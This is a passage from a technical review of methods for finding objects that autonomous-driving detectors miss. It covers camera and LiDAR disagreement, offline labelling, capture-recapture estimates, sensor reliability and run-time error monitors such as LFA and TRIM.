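Hu's comparison measures how badly the detector missed each reference object, which helps with ranking candidates. For each detector box, it multiplies the box's overlap with the reference object by a number for how well their classes agree, then keeps the highest score. If the detector labels a truck as a car, with an overlap of 0.8 and a class agreement of 0.9, the score is 0.72 and the truck counts as 28% missed. A reference object that no box overlaps counts as 100% missed, so a reviewer would look at it first.

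### Where camera and LiDAR detectors disagree

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often a camera detector and a LiDAR detector find the same objects. They used labelled data, so they could count the objects that both detectors missed as well as those that only one found.

They ran StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, and TransFusion-L, which uses only LiDAR, on the same frames. A labelled object counted as found if one of the detector's boxes overlapped its label with an IoU above 0.3, seen from above. The confidence threshold was also 0.3. They then sorted about 400,000 objects by whether both detectors, only one or neither had found them. The objects came from nuScenes (187,544), Waymo (about 191,000) and KITTI (about 19,000).

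The table gives the nuScenes results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the LiDAR detector's misses that the camera detector found.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | LiDAR misses found by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 22 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 27 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 24 |
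| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 19 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 10 |
| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 67 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 36 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 18 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 6 |

The LiDAR and camera detectors missed the same 37.1% of pedestrians and 23.0% of cars. The share of objects that both missed rose from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50 metres. The camera detector worked well as a check at close range, where it found two thirds of the LiDAR detector's misses, but poorly at long range, where most of the misses were.

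The camera was most useful for small objects. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Cao and colleagues explain that a small object returns few laser points at distances where the camera image still shows enough detail to detect it. They stress that camera-only detections peak at 10 to 30 metres, where engineers usually trust LiDAR more, though the peak is only slightly higher than the figure for objects within 10 metres.

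The LiDAR detector's recall was on average 7 percentage points higher than the camera detector's in front of the car and 20 points higher behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the rear nuScenes camera's wider lens is a likely cause. Checking LiDAR with cameras will therefore probably reveal a smaller share of its misses behind the car than in front.

A stronger detector is also better at finding what another detector missed. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with FCOS3D, a much weaker camera detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. FCOS3D therefore found about 13% of the pedestrians the LiDAR detector had missed, compared with 27% for StreamPETR.

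The study doesn't show how many false candidates an engineer would have to review, because it starts from labelled objects and leaves out boxes that don't match a real object.

### Why these are not a deployed car's miss rates

The study tested two public research detectors separately, whereas a car with both sensors normally combines their data. The 37.1% therefore does not mean that a self-driving car misses more than a third of pedestrians. A detector that uses the combined data may find a pedestrian from weak evidence in each sensor, even if neither single-sensor detector scores her high enough. A tracker may also keep estimating her position during frames in which the detector misses her.

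The matching rule also raises the figure for pedestrians. If a standard pedestrian box sits 0.5 metres too far forward, its IoU is 0.29 and the pedestrian counts as missed, whereas a standard car box can be about 2.5 metres off before that happens. Cao and colleagues intend their labels to separate missed objects from badly located ones, but this rule mixes the two, particularly for pedestrians seen by a camera, which measures distance poorly. They found that the main patterns mostly held at other overlap and confidence thresholds, but this doesn't show that the percentages are reliable.

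The percentages also count an object again in every frame where it appears. The 6,019 frames contain 187,544 objects, or about 31 per frame, and many of these are the same parked cars and waiting pedestrians. Some of the objects are far from the car's path.

The study leaves out anyone the annotators overlooked and people recorded only by the camera, whom nuScenes doesn't label. These omissions make its figures too low. Cao and colleagues also did not analyse light or weather.

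### A map of each sensor's reliability

Cao and colleagues used the same labels to improve detectors that combine the two sensors. Their Modality Reliability Map divides the area around the car into cells and predicts the recall of the camera and LiDAR detectors in each. The prediction uses only the cell's distance, direction and density of LiDAR points, which are all available before any objects are detected.

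A small added layer uses the map to decide how much weight each sensor gets in a cell. If S is a sensor's predicted recall and s is a score that the network computes from that sensor's data, the sensor's weight is proportional to

eˢ × S^λ,

where λ is a learned number that controls the map's influence. Suppose the two sensors' scores are equal and λ is 1. In a cell with a predicted recall of 0.3 for the camera and 0.6 for LiDAR, the camera gets a third of the weight and LiDAR two thirds.

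Cao and colleagues added the layer to four existing detectors, trained it on one part of nuScenes and tested it on another. They measured mean average precision (mAP), AP averaged over object classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | mAP before | mAP with the map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 (not significant) |

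The same extra training without the map raised BEVFusion's mAP by 0.3, so the map probably accounts for most of its gain. A map with random values lowered mAP by 0.2. The gains were smaller for FUTR3D and GAFusion, which already adjust how they combine the sensors.

A gain of 1.3 mAP is modest, and it doesn't show how many more pedestrians the detector found. An engineer looking for misses may find the map more useful for showing where both sensors are weak. If the predicted recall in a cell is low for both, a lack of detections there is weak evidence that the cell is empty.

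### Ensembles of detectors

A car may not have a second type of sensor, as with Tesla's camera-only cars. An engineer can still run several detectors with different architectures or training data on the same images and review the places where they disagree. The extra models don't have to fit on the car's computer, because they run on recordings.

However, different networks tend to fail on the same inputs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested this with networks that classify small images such as handwritten characters, varying the training data, architecture and random starting values. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the networks always fail together.

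To see what this means for a checker, suppose two networks each fail on 10% of objects. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.60, they both fail on

0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064,

or 6.4%. The second network then reveals only 36% of the first one's errors, compared with 90% if they were independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different simulated sensors, which were different views of a three-dimensional digit, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but a substantial part of it remained. These were toy problems, so the 0.60 shouldn't be applied to pedestrian detection. The results are still a good reason to measure how much two detectors'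 errors overlap before relying on one to check the other.

Ensembles can also help find pedestrians whom human annotators missed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a process in which detectors flag possible errors in pedestrian labels and people check them. When expert annotators audited 200 random images with corrected labels, they found only two more pedestrians who were arguably missing (2 in 379, or about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.9%). One of the two was almost completely hidden by a car. The result is encouraging for detectors combined with human review, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would do alone.

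### Offline models that see later frames

A detector in a moving car has to decide immediately, using what its sensors have recorded so far. An offline model can take hours and use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment it is analyzing. Researchers call this offline approach offboard 3D detection.

Typically, a large detector first finds objects in each frame, often using the points from several neighbouring frames. A tracker then links the boxes forwards and backwards in time. A model refines each track using all the sensor data on that object, so a clear view at 10 metres helps establish its size and position at 40 metres. Finally, the engineer compares the refined tracks with the output of the car's own detector.

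Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road and the car's detector first finds her at 18 metres. The offline model recognises her at 15 metres, where she is easy to see, and tracks her back through earlier frames to 45 metres, where she is only a handful of LiDAR points. Every frame between 45 and 18 metres becomes a candidate miss. This method is particularly good at finding late detections because it uses later frames, which the car's detector did not have at the time.

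An offline track built with hindsight can also suggest misses in frames where the detector had nothing to detect. If a van hid the pedestrian completely until she was 20 metres away, the track may still place her behind the van in earlier frames. The engineer should check that the sensors recorded some part of her in each frame before calling it a miss.

*BeyondSight* (2026) gives a sense of how much later frames help locate hidden objects. It generated labels for objects in nuScenes while they were out of view and measured the position errors. The average error was 0.24 metres when it could interpolate between sightings on both sides of the gap, and 0.56 metres when it had to extrapolate beyond the last available sighting. The comparison is rough because the interpolated gaps may have been shorter or the objects slower. The average error also rose with time out of view, from 0.14 metres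 in the first two seconds to 1.11 metres between four and six seconds.

For pedestrians, the average error was 0.37 metres, and a tenth of errors were larger than 0.95 metres. Under the overlap rule Cao and colleagues used, an error of that size would turn a correct detection into a false candidate. Matching by centre distance would be safer, since 97% of the pedestrian labels in *BeyondSight* were within 2 metres of the right place.

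Automatic labelling makes it possible to check far more driving than people could label. *4DLidarOpen* (2026), a LiDAR dataset, has 10.9 hours of automatically labelled driving and less than 0.8 hours of human-labelled driving. The automatic labels average 58 objects per frame, compared with 69 and 63 in the two human-labelled parts. The automatic average could be lower because the streets were quieter or because the automatic process missed objects, and the averages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

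Even a large offline model is limited to what the car's sensors recorded. If a pedestrian in dark clothes stands behind a parked car for the whole drive past, no later frame shows her clearly. A different viewpoint could help. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) aligns drone images with LiDAR data from the ground to label the full extent of objects, including parts hidden from the ground sensor. Its results depend on accurate timing between the drone and the ground sensor. A developer can't fly a drone over a whole fleet, but a few staged recordings could show which objects an offline model tends to miss because the car's sensors didn't capture them.

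### Searching logs by description

An engineer who knows which scenes a detector struggles with, such as pedestrians stepping out between parked vehicles in the rain, may want to find more of them. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, let engineers search for such scenes in ordinary language.

One approach is to give a vision-language model the recording and ask whether a described scene occurs in it. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this with 10,000 descriptions of interactions between road users, drawn from 1,000 driving logs. A correct answer had to identify the right moment and the right road users, and off-the-shelf models performed poorly. Each log is 15 seconds long, so the collection covers only about four hours of driving, a small fraction of what a fleet records.

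RefAV instead uses a language model to turn the description into a program, as *SMc2f* (2026) explains. The program combines ready-made functions that check, for example, whether an object is at a pedestrian crossing, is accelerating or has another object in front of it. It then runs over every object track in the log. *SMc2f* points out that repeating this for each query is computationally inefficient, and proposes a coarse search followed by a finer one.

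Two entries to a 2026 competition based on these logs add steps meant to make the programs more accurate. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), an AI coding agent writes the program, improves it using labelled examples and checks whether it matches the description. A vision-language model then reviews the results to remove false positives. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) runs each program on real logs and uses the output to correct systematic mistakes.

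These searches can overlook misses because they run on tracks that a detector produced, and *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* notes that such tracks can have missing detections. If the detector missed a pedestrian on a crossing, she has no track, so a search for pedestrians on crossings won't return her. Searching an offline model's tracks instead would reduce the problem. AutoMine also adds functions that examine the images. These could find things the tracks lack, but not if a program uses them only to check existing tracks.

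An engineer could also search for other road users reacting to a pedestrian the detector missed. For example, a car waiting at a crossing with nothing detected in front of it might be yielding to a pedestrian. The driver might instead be distracted or waiting for a passenger, so someone would have to review the results.

Some image models can label objects from a list of class names, without using the detector's tracks. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compared labels from several of these models with human labels. In one daytime driving scene, YOLOW's labels were more accurate than the human ones. In a night scene, another model labelled a train as a bus. These are single examples, but they suggest that such models could be useful for checking a detector if an engineer first measures their recall at night.

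### Estimating joint misses by capture-recapture

Every checker leaves some joint misses. Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, can estimate how many there are without labels. The earlier two-annotator example uses this method. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes its use in quality control, where two inspectors examine the same items. The estimate requires the number of defects that both inspectors found, the number that only the first found, and the number that only the second found.

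Let b be the number of pedestrians that both detectors found, c the number that only the camera found and l the number that only LiDAR found. The unknown number of joint misses is j. Among the pedestrians LiDAR found, the camera's recall was b/(b + l). If the two detectors fail independently, the camera should have the same recall among the pedestrians LiDAR missed, which is c/(c + j). Setting the two equal gives

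j = c × l / b.

Cao and colleagues did not make this estimate, but their figures are a good test of it because they also counted the joint misses. The following calculation applies the formula to their pedestrian percentages:

13.7 × 20.8 / 28.4 = 10.0.

Independence therefore predicts that both detectors missed about 10% of the labelled pedestrians. The observed figure was 37.1%, almost four times as high.

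The estimate fails because pedestrians who are hard for one sensor to detect tend to be hard for the other. The camera found 58% of the pedestrians that LiDAR found, but only 27% of those that LiDAR missed. A pedestrian at twice the distance covers about a quarter as many pixels and returns about a quarter as many laser points. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors because they usually sit close together on the car. In Cao and colleagues' data, 82% of distant pedestrians with few LiDAR points were missed by both detectors.

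An example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are 100 easy pedestrians and 100 hard ones. Each detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the detectors fail independently within each group.

| | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

The formula gives 18 × 18 / 82, or about 4 joint misses, when applied to the totals, but the actual number is 82. Almost all the pedestrians that both detectors found were easy, so using the totals amounts to assuming that the undetected pedestrians were easy too. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct answers of 1 and 81.

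This suggests dividing the data into slices of similar difficulty. The next table, also calculated from Cao and colleagues' percentages, shows that slicing by distance is not enough.

| Objects | Estimated joint misses | Observed joint misses | Observed ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 10.0% | 37.1% | 3.7 |
| Cars | 2.0% | 23.0% | 11.5 |
| Within 10 m | 2.0% | 5.2% | 2.6 |
| 10–30 m | 5.6% | 19.7% | 3.5 |
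| 30–50 m | 6.9% | 35.2% | 5.1 |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.7% | 58.3% | 15.6 |

No distance band has an estimate above 6.9%, so the combined estimate can't be above 6.9% either, but the observed average was 31.2%. The estimate is lower beyond 50 metres than at 30 to 50 metres, even though the real figure is much higher. A developer who relied on these estimates would conclude that detection improves with distance.

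The ratio in the last column varies from 2.6 to 15.6 even within this one dataset, so measuring it on labelled data and using it to correct estimates from unlabelled logs may not be reliable. For example, a correction measured on sunny city streets could be badly wrong on a dark road.

In unlabelled logs, false alarms also raise the estimate, as they did with the temporal and stereo cues. The two errors may partly cancel out, so the estimate could look plausible and still be unreliable.

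### Redundant sensors and correlated errors

Shared failures also undermine a common safety argument, which assumes that a car's sensors fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing by direct testing that a camera system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. If a car has several independent sensors, each can be much less reliable, because a dangerous error requires several to fail at once. A developer could then test each sensor separately with far less driving.

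*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much this argument depends on sensors making errors independently. Its hypothetical car has three identical sensors, each of which makes one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. The sensors take a majority vote, so the system fails when at least two of them make an error in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle.

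If the errors are independent, the system fails about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ times an hour. For rare errors, the correlation ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor fails given that another has. There are three pairs of sensors, so the system's error rate is about 3ρ times that of a single sensor when ρ is small but correlated failures still far outnumber coincidental ones. With ρ = 0.00001, the system fails about 3 × 10⁻¹² times an hour, which is about 7 million times the rate for independent errors.

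Dependence between sensors has just as large an effect on how much testing is needed. Suppose the whole system may make at most one error in 10 million hours. With fully independent sensors, 40 hours of error-free driving would be enough to show with 95% probability that each sensor is good enough. With fully dependent sensors, it would take 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor.

Cao and colleagues' pedestrian figures give a correlation of about 0.31 between the camera's misses and LiDAR's misses, so the two sensors are far from independent. This isn't directly comparable with the ρ of Berk and colleagues, who consider rare safety-relevant errors, while most of the missed pedestrians in nuScenes were probably in no danger. But it makes a ρ as low as 0.00001 hard to assume without evidence.

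Berk and colleagues expect that demonstrating a low correlation will require more test driving, which may cancel the savings. In their example, the system fails whenever two sensors fail together, so directly showing that pairs of sensors rarely fail together takes about as much driving as directly testing the whole system.

### Estimating reliability without ground truth

Two sensors give three counts (both, first only and second only), which are just enough to estimate three unknowns (the number of objects and the recall of each sensor) but not a correlation between the sensors' errors. Five sensors give 31 combinations of detections, so a statistical model can also estimate how some of their errors depend on one another. The model still has to assume something about the objects that all five missed.

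*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates each sensor's reliability and the dependence between the sensors' errors only by comparing their outputs. On synthetic data, the estimates were correct when the model described the dependence adequately. The main difficulty, as Berk and colleagues note, is that a developer without ground truth has to find another way to check whether the description is adequate.

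In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth*, the first test on real data, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) used an area that five sensors could all see and compared the estimates with a reference from high-resolution LiDAR and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but didn't match the reference exactly. That may be enough to notice that a sensor has failed badly, but it isn't enough to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 15%.

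In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with object data from the Waymo dataset. They converted the objects each sensor detected into a record of which parts of the surroundings were occupied. Some estimates were close to the true values, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. A developer without ground truth can't tell which parameters gave the close estimates.

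### Checking places where no detector found anything

A more dependable way to estimate joint misses is to have people look for them. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) describes a method for a single detector. A person looks at random samples from the parts of the images where the detector output nothing, and stops after finding a set number of objects. The estimated number of misses is the share of samples that contain an object multiplied by the total number of possible samples. In the experiments, people viewed samples in pairs to save time, because they could dismiss both at a glance.

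The same method works for two detectors if the samples come only from places where neither output a box. Suppose a set of recordings contains a million such places, each about the size of a pedestrian, and a reviewer checks 20,000 of them before finding the tenth pedestrian. That is 0.05% of the places checked, which gives an estimate of about 500 pedestrians that both detectors missed, with a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 850.

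This doesn't require the two detectors to fail independently, but it takes a lot of work because most samples are empty road, walls and sky. A developer could reduce the work by using the reliability map of Cao and colleagues to take more samples from cells where both sensors have low predicted recall. The results could then be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

Varying object size is a practical difficulty, since a pedestrian at 60 metres fills a much smaller part of the image than one at 10 metres. The 2014 paper left this problem for future work. One solution would be to treat each distance band separately. Like human labels, the estimate also leaves out anyone a person can't recognise in the recording.

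## Flagging likely misses while the car drives

A run-time monitor estimates whether the detector is missing something while the car drives, and flags likely misses without needing ground truth. Checking saved logs offline happens too late to help a pedestrian the car is approaching, and it finds misses only in the seconds of driving that the car saved.

### Two uses of a flag

A flag can make the car more cautious immediately, or it can trigger the car to save the surrounding seconds of sensor data for engineers to study.

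The cautious response to a likely miss depends on who is responsible for driving. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey of monitoring methods by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, gives two examples. A Level 3 car, which otherwise drives itself, can ask a human to take over. A Level 4 car, which needs no human driver within its operating area, can perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping in a safe place.

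For either response, the flag has to come early enough to act on, and false alarms have to be rare. The flag also has to include the suspected pedestrian's location, since braking helps if the pedestrian is ahead of the car but not behind it.

A flag used to save data can come much later and be much less accurate than one used to brake the car. If the car keeps the last minute of recordings in memory, a flag that comes several seconds late can still preserve the miss. An engineer can search the whole scene for the missing object, and a false alarm only uses up storage and reviewing time. A flag that is right one time in four may therefore justify saving ten seconds of driving, though it is a poor reason to brake hard.

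### Reading the detector's internal activations

A detector processes an image in layers, each of which outputs grids of numbers called activations. The final boxes summarise only a small part of these activations. A pedestrian in shadow may produce a weak response in some layers but still get no box. The activations may also show that a scene is dark, crowded or similar in some other way to scenes where the detector often fails. A monitor can be a small second network trained to recognise such patterns.

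In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built a monitor of this type for camera detectors. They trained a detector and froze it, then ran it on labelled images it had not seen in training. They marked each image as an error if the detector missed at least one labelled vehicle or person, using an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5. The monitor then learned to predict this mark from the detector's activations. Unseen images matter because a detector misses fewer objects in its own training images, so a monitor trained on those would have too few failures to learn from.

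LFA reads four layers of the detector. It averages each grid over the whole image, which reduces the four layers to 3,840 numbers. It also learns how much weight to give each layer. The averaging keeps the monitor small and fast but discards the position of every response, so LFA can flag an image but can't show where the missed object is.

Keser and Knoll's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of error frames that the monitor flags against the share of error-free frames that it flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen error frame scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free frame. For example, if two error frames score 0.8 and 0.4, and three error-free frames score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the error frame scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random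 scores would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

The table gives LFA's results for two detectors, with the AUROC of two simpler monitors for comparison. One monitor uses only the detector's confidence scores, and the other uses only its last layer. The final column is calculated from the published recall and F1 score.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames LFA failed to flag | LFA flags that were right |
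|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 21% | 98% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 20% | 62% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 13% | 89% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3% | 69% |

On KITTI, reading several layers helped. Most of the benefit came from the extra layers rather than how they were weighted, since giving all four equal weight still reached 0.82 with Faster R-CNN. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light, LFA was barely better than a monitor that used only confidence scores. A developer whose cars drive in all conditions will probably see results closer to those on BDD100K.

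The 98% for DETR on KITTI is less impressive than it looks. The last-layer monitor flagged 94% of the error frames there, with an F1 score of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.89. If the F1 score describes the error frames, as is usual, these figures can all be correct only if at least about 59% of all frames contained a miss. In that case, a monitor that flagged every frame would also be right most of the time.

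Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on KITTI images with incomplete labels and suggest that LFA can identify gaps in perception where labels are missing. But the detector had found the unlabelled object in both images, so neither example shows the detector missing an unlabelled object.

### Adding earlier frames

Misses often develop over time, for example as a van gradually hides a cyclist. TRIM, the LiDAR monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, therefore uses activations from the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds. It reduces each grid of activations to five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then processes the numbers from all four frames.

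Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on nuScenes with the CenterPoint detector. They considered only road users in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. They counted a frame as an error if any of these road users had no box of the right class within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) were errors.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with four. Both versions had the same features and training settings, so the earlier frames probably caused the improvement, but it is small. The best version scored 0.736 on the scenes the researchers used to tune it, so its performance varied between sets of scenes by more than the 0.018 that the earlier frames added.

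TRIM can also estimate whether the detector will miss something in a later frame. A version that read three layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for the frame 1.5 seconds later. This result doesn't show that TRIM can warn of a miss before it begins. Many misses last longer than 1.5 seconds, so a monitor that only detected current misses would also score well on the later frame.

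The monitor adds little computation. Its final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and summarising the activations takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. Its main drawback is its false alarms.

### Why low confidence was a poor signal

A simpler monitor would flag frames in which the detector has low confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues tested this, using the highest box score in each frame as the measure of confidence. The AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than chance. Averaging over four frames lowered it to 0.423.

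When a detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no box to score, so the highest score in the frame belongs to some other object, such as a parked car that the detector found easily.

This explains why confidence would be uninformative but not why it would be worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects. Suppose one frame shows a single distant car, which the detector finds with a score of 0.7. A second frame shows fifteen road users, and the detector finds fourteen of them, with a top score of 0.95. The monitor would flag the first frame and pass the second, although only the second contains a miss. Treating a high top score as the warning instead would raise the AUROC to 0.564.

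The confidence-based monitor in Keser and Knoll's tests did much better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85. It was a trained classifier, so it could learn how scores relate to misses, whereas the monitor in the TRIM tests followed a fixed rule. Confidence scores can therefore provide some information about misses, but a low top score is not a reliable warning.

Crowding may also explain some of TRIM's performance. If crowded frames contain more misses, a monitor can beat chance by detecting crowds, even if it doesn't respond to any particular missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues did not compare TRIM with a monitor that only counts the detector's boxes. Developers can easily add this comparison, and should do so before concluding that an activation monitor finds misses.

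### What TRIM's false-alarm rates mean in use

AUROC doesn't show how often a monitor would raise a flag on the road. That depends on the threshold and on how common misses are. If a share π of frames contain a miss, and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, then

share of all frames flagged = rπ + f(1 − π),

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For TRIM's test frames, π is 0.1525. The first two columns of the table give published results for TRIM's best version, and the other three are calculated from these formulas.

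| Error frames caught (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | All frames flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 28% | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 55% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

At nuScenes' two labelled frames a second, a minute of driving gives 120 frames, of which about 18 contain a miss. At the threshold that catches 95% of frames with misses, TRIM flags about 95 frames, 17 of which contain a miss. At the threshold that catches half, it flags 33, of which about 9 contain a miss.

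Neither setting would work as a signal to brake. The first would have the car slowing down most of the time. The second would still slow it in more than a quarter of all frames, and would give no warning in half of the frames with a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise conclude that TRIM is suited to use alongside other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

At the most sensitive setting, the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. A flag raises the chance of a miss only from 15% to 18%, while its absence lowers the chance to 4%. But only about a fifth of frames go unflagged.

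TRIM is more useful for choosing which frames to save. To find 100 frames with misses, a reviewer would need to check about 656 random frames, or about 366 flagged ones at the 50% setting. That reduction is worthwhile for a monitor that takes so little compute, although many of the 100 frames would show the same object at different moments.

The saving depends on how often the detector misses something. Suppose a better detector misses something in only 1.5% of frames, and the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. At the 50% setting, the share of correct flags falls from 27% to about 3%. Flagged frames are still about twice as likely as random frames to contain a miss, but a reviewer would have to reject about 97 of every 100. Developers with the best detectors therefore need the most accurate monitors.

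### Cross-checking the car's modules

A car with several sensors can also compare their outputs. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Antonante and colleagues developed a method, which they call fault identification, that finds the faulty sensor by combining many comparisons.

They applied it to Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles separately with camera, LiDAR and radar, then fuses the results. This gives four lists of obstacles, which form six pairs. Each pair gets three tests, so there are 18 in total. The tests check whether the two lists contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both can cover, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agree.

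Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and radar and LiDAR detect her but the camera does not. The three count tests between sensors give the following results.

| Lists compared | Obstacles in each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | 3 and 4 | Fail |
| Camera and radar | 3 and 4 | Fail |
| LiDAR and radar | 4 and 4 | Pass |

A single fault in the camera explains all three results. Blaming LiDAR and radar would require two faults that happened to produce matching errors. One algorithm that Antonante and colleagues tested looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the failed tests. Another, a factor graph, learns from labelled examples how often each test is wrong, then calculates the most probable set of faults. It can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

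Antonante and colleagues tested these algorithms in a driving simulator, with scenarios such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. A much simpler rule, which blamed whichever sensor the designers considered less reliable, was 92.4% accurate. Most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so a monitor can be highly accurate while reporting few of them. The factor graph missed a third of the faults that occurred (67% recall), and 85% of the faults it reported were real (85% precision).

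The best algorithm also depended on the purpose. In detecting only whether anything was wrong, a rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph. A car could use the simple rule for warnings, and engineers could use the factor graph on the same tests to find which module to repair.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds, but the monitor only reports faults and does not control the car.

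The alarm then stopped while the deer was still in front of the car. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected it, so their lists agreed and every test passed. A car that had slowed for the alarm might have sped up again. Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test, which would take into account that an obstacle leaving the radar's view has probably not disappeared.

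Joint misses like the deer also limit how many faults the method is guaranteed to identify. If every test failed whenever either of its lists contained a fault, the 18 tests could identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when both lists are wrong in the same way, the guarantee covers only up to three faults. If a test may pass even when just one list is wrong, there is no guarantee.

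The count test can pass even when the camera misses a pedestrian, because a phantom detection elsewhere can make its count match LiDAR's. The position test may then fail, because it would pair the phantom with the pedestrian and find them far apart. However, the monitor could report a misplaced obstacle instead of a missed one.

Records of past failures could help with joint misses because they don't depend on the sensors' current output. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues describes monitors that store how well a system performed at each location and look up that record when the system returns. A car could slow down at a junction where earlier drives had many confirmed misses, even if none of its sensors currently detects anything there. According to the survey, performance at a location can change with weather or construction, so the records would need regular updating.

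### Saving data when someone reacts

Developers also use triggers to choose recordings. A trigger is a rule that saves data when a particular event occurs. Many triggers depend on what a person or the car does, so they don't require an estimate of the detector's errors.

In a supervised car, a driver taking over is an obvious trigger for flagging a possible miss. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the software ignored, the recording contains both the miss and the driver's response. But drivers take over for many other reasons. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta and found that some disengaged the system because they anticipated a failure. In those cases the software may have been about to brake correctly, but the recording can't show whether it would have braked because the driver acted first. Replaying the sensor data through the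 detector can at least show whether it had found the pedestrian.

This trigger doesn't flag any miss that the driver didn't notice or didn't need to act on, such as an undetected pedestrian who stayed on the pavement. It also can't be used in a robotaxi without a driver.

Hard braking is a useful trigger for saving recordings of late detections. In the earlier braking example, the car needed to brake at 2.7 m/s² after a prompt detection and 5.0 m/s² after a late one, so a trigger set at 4 m/s² would save only the late one. The trigger would also save recordings of hard braking for a false alarm or for a child who ran out from behind a van, so someone has to sort them.

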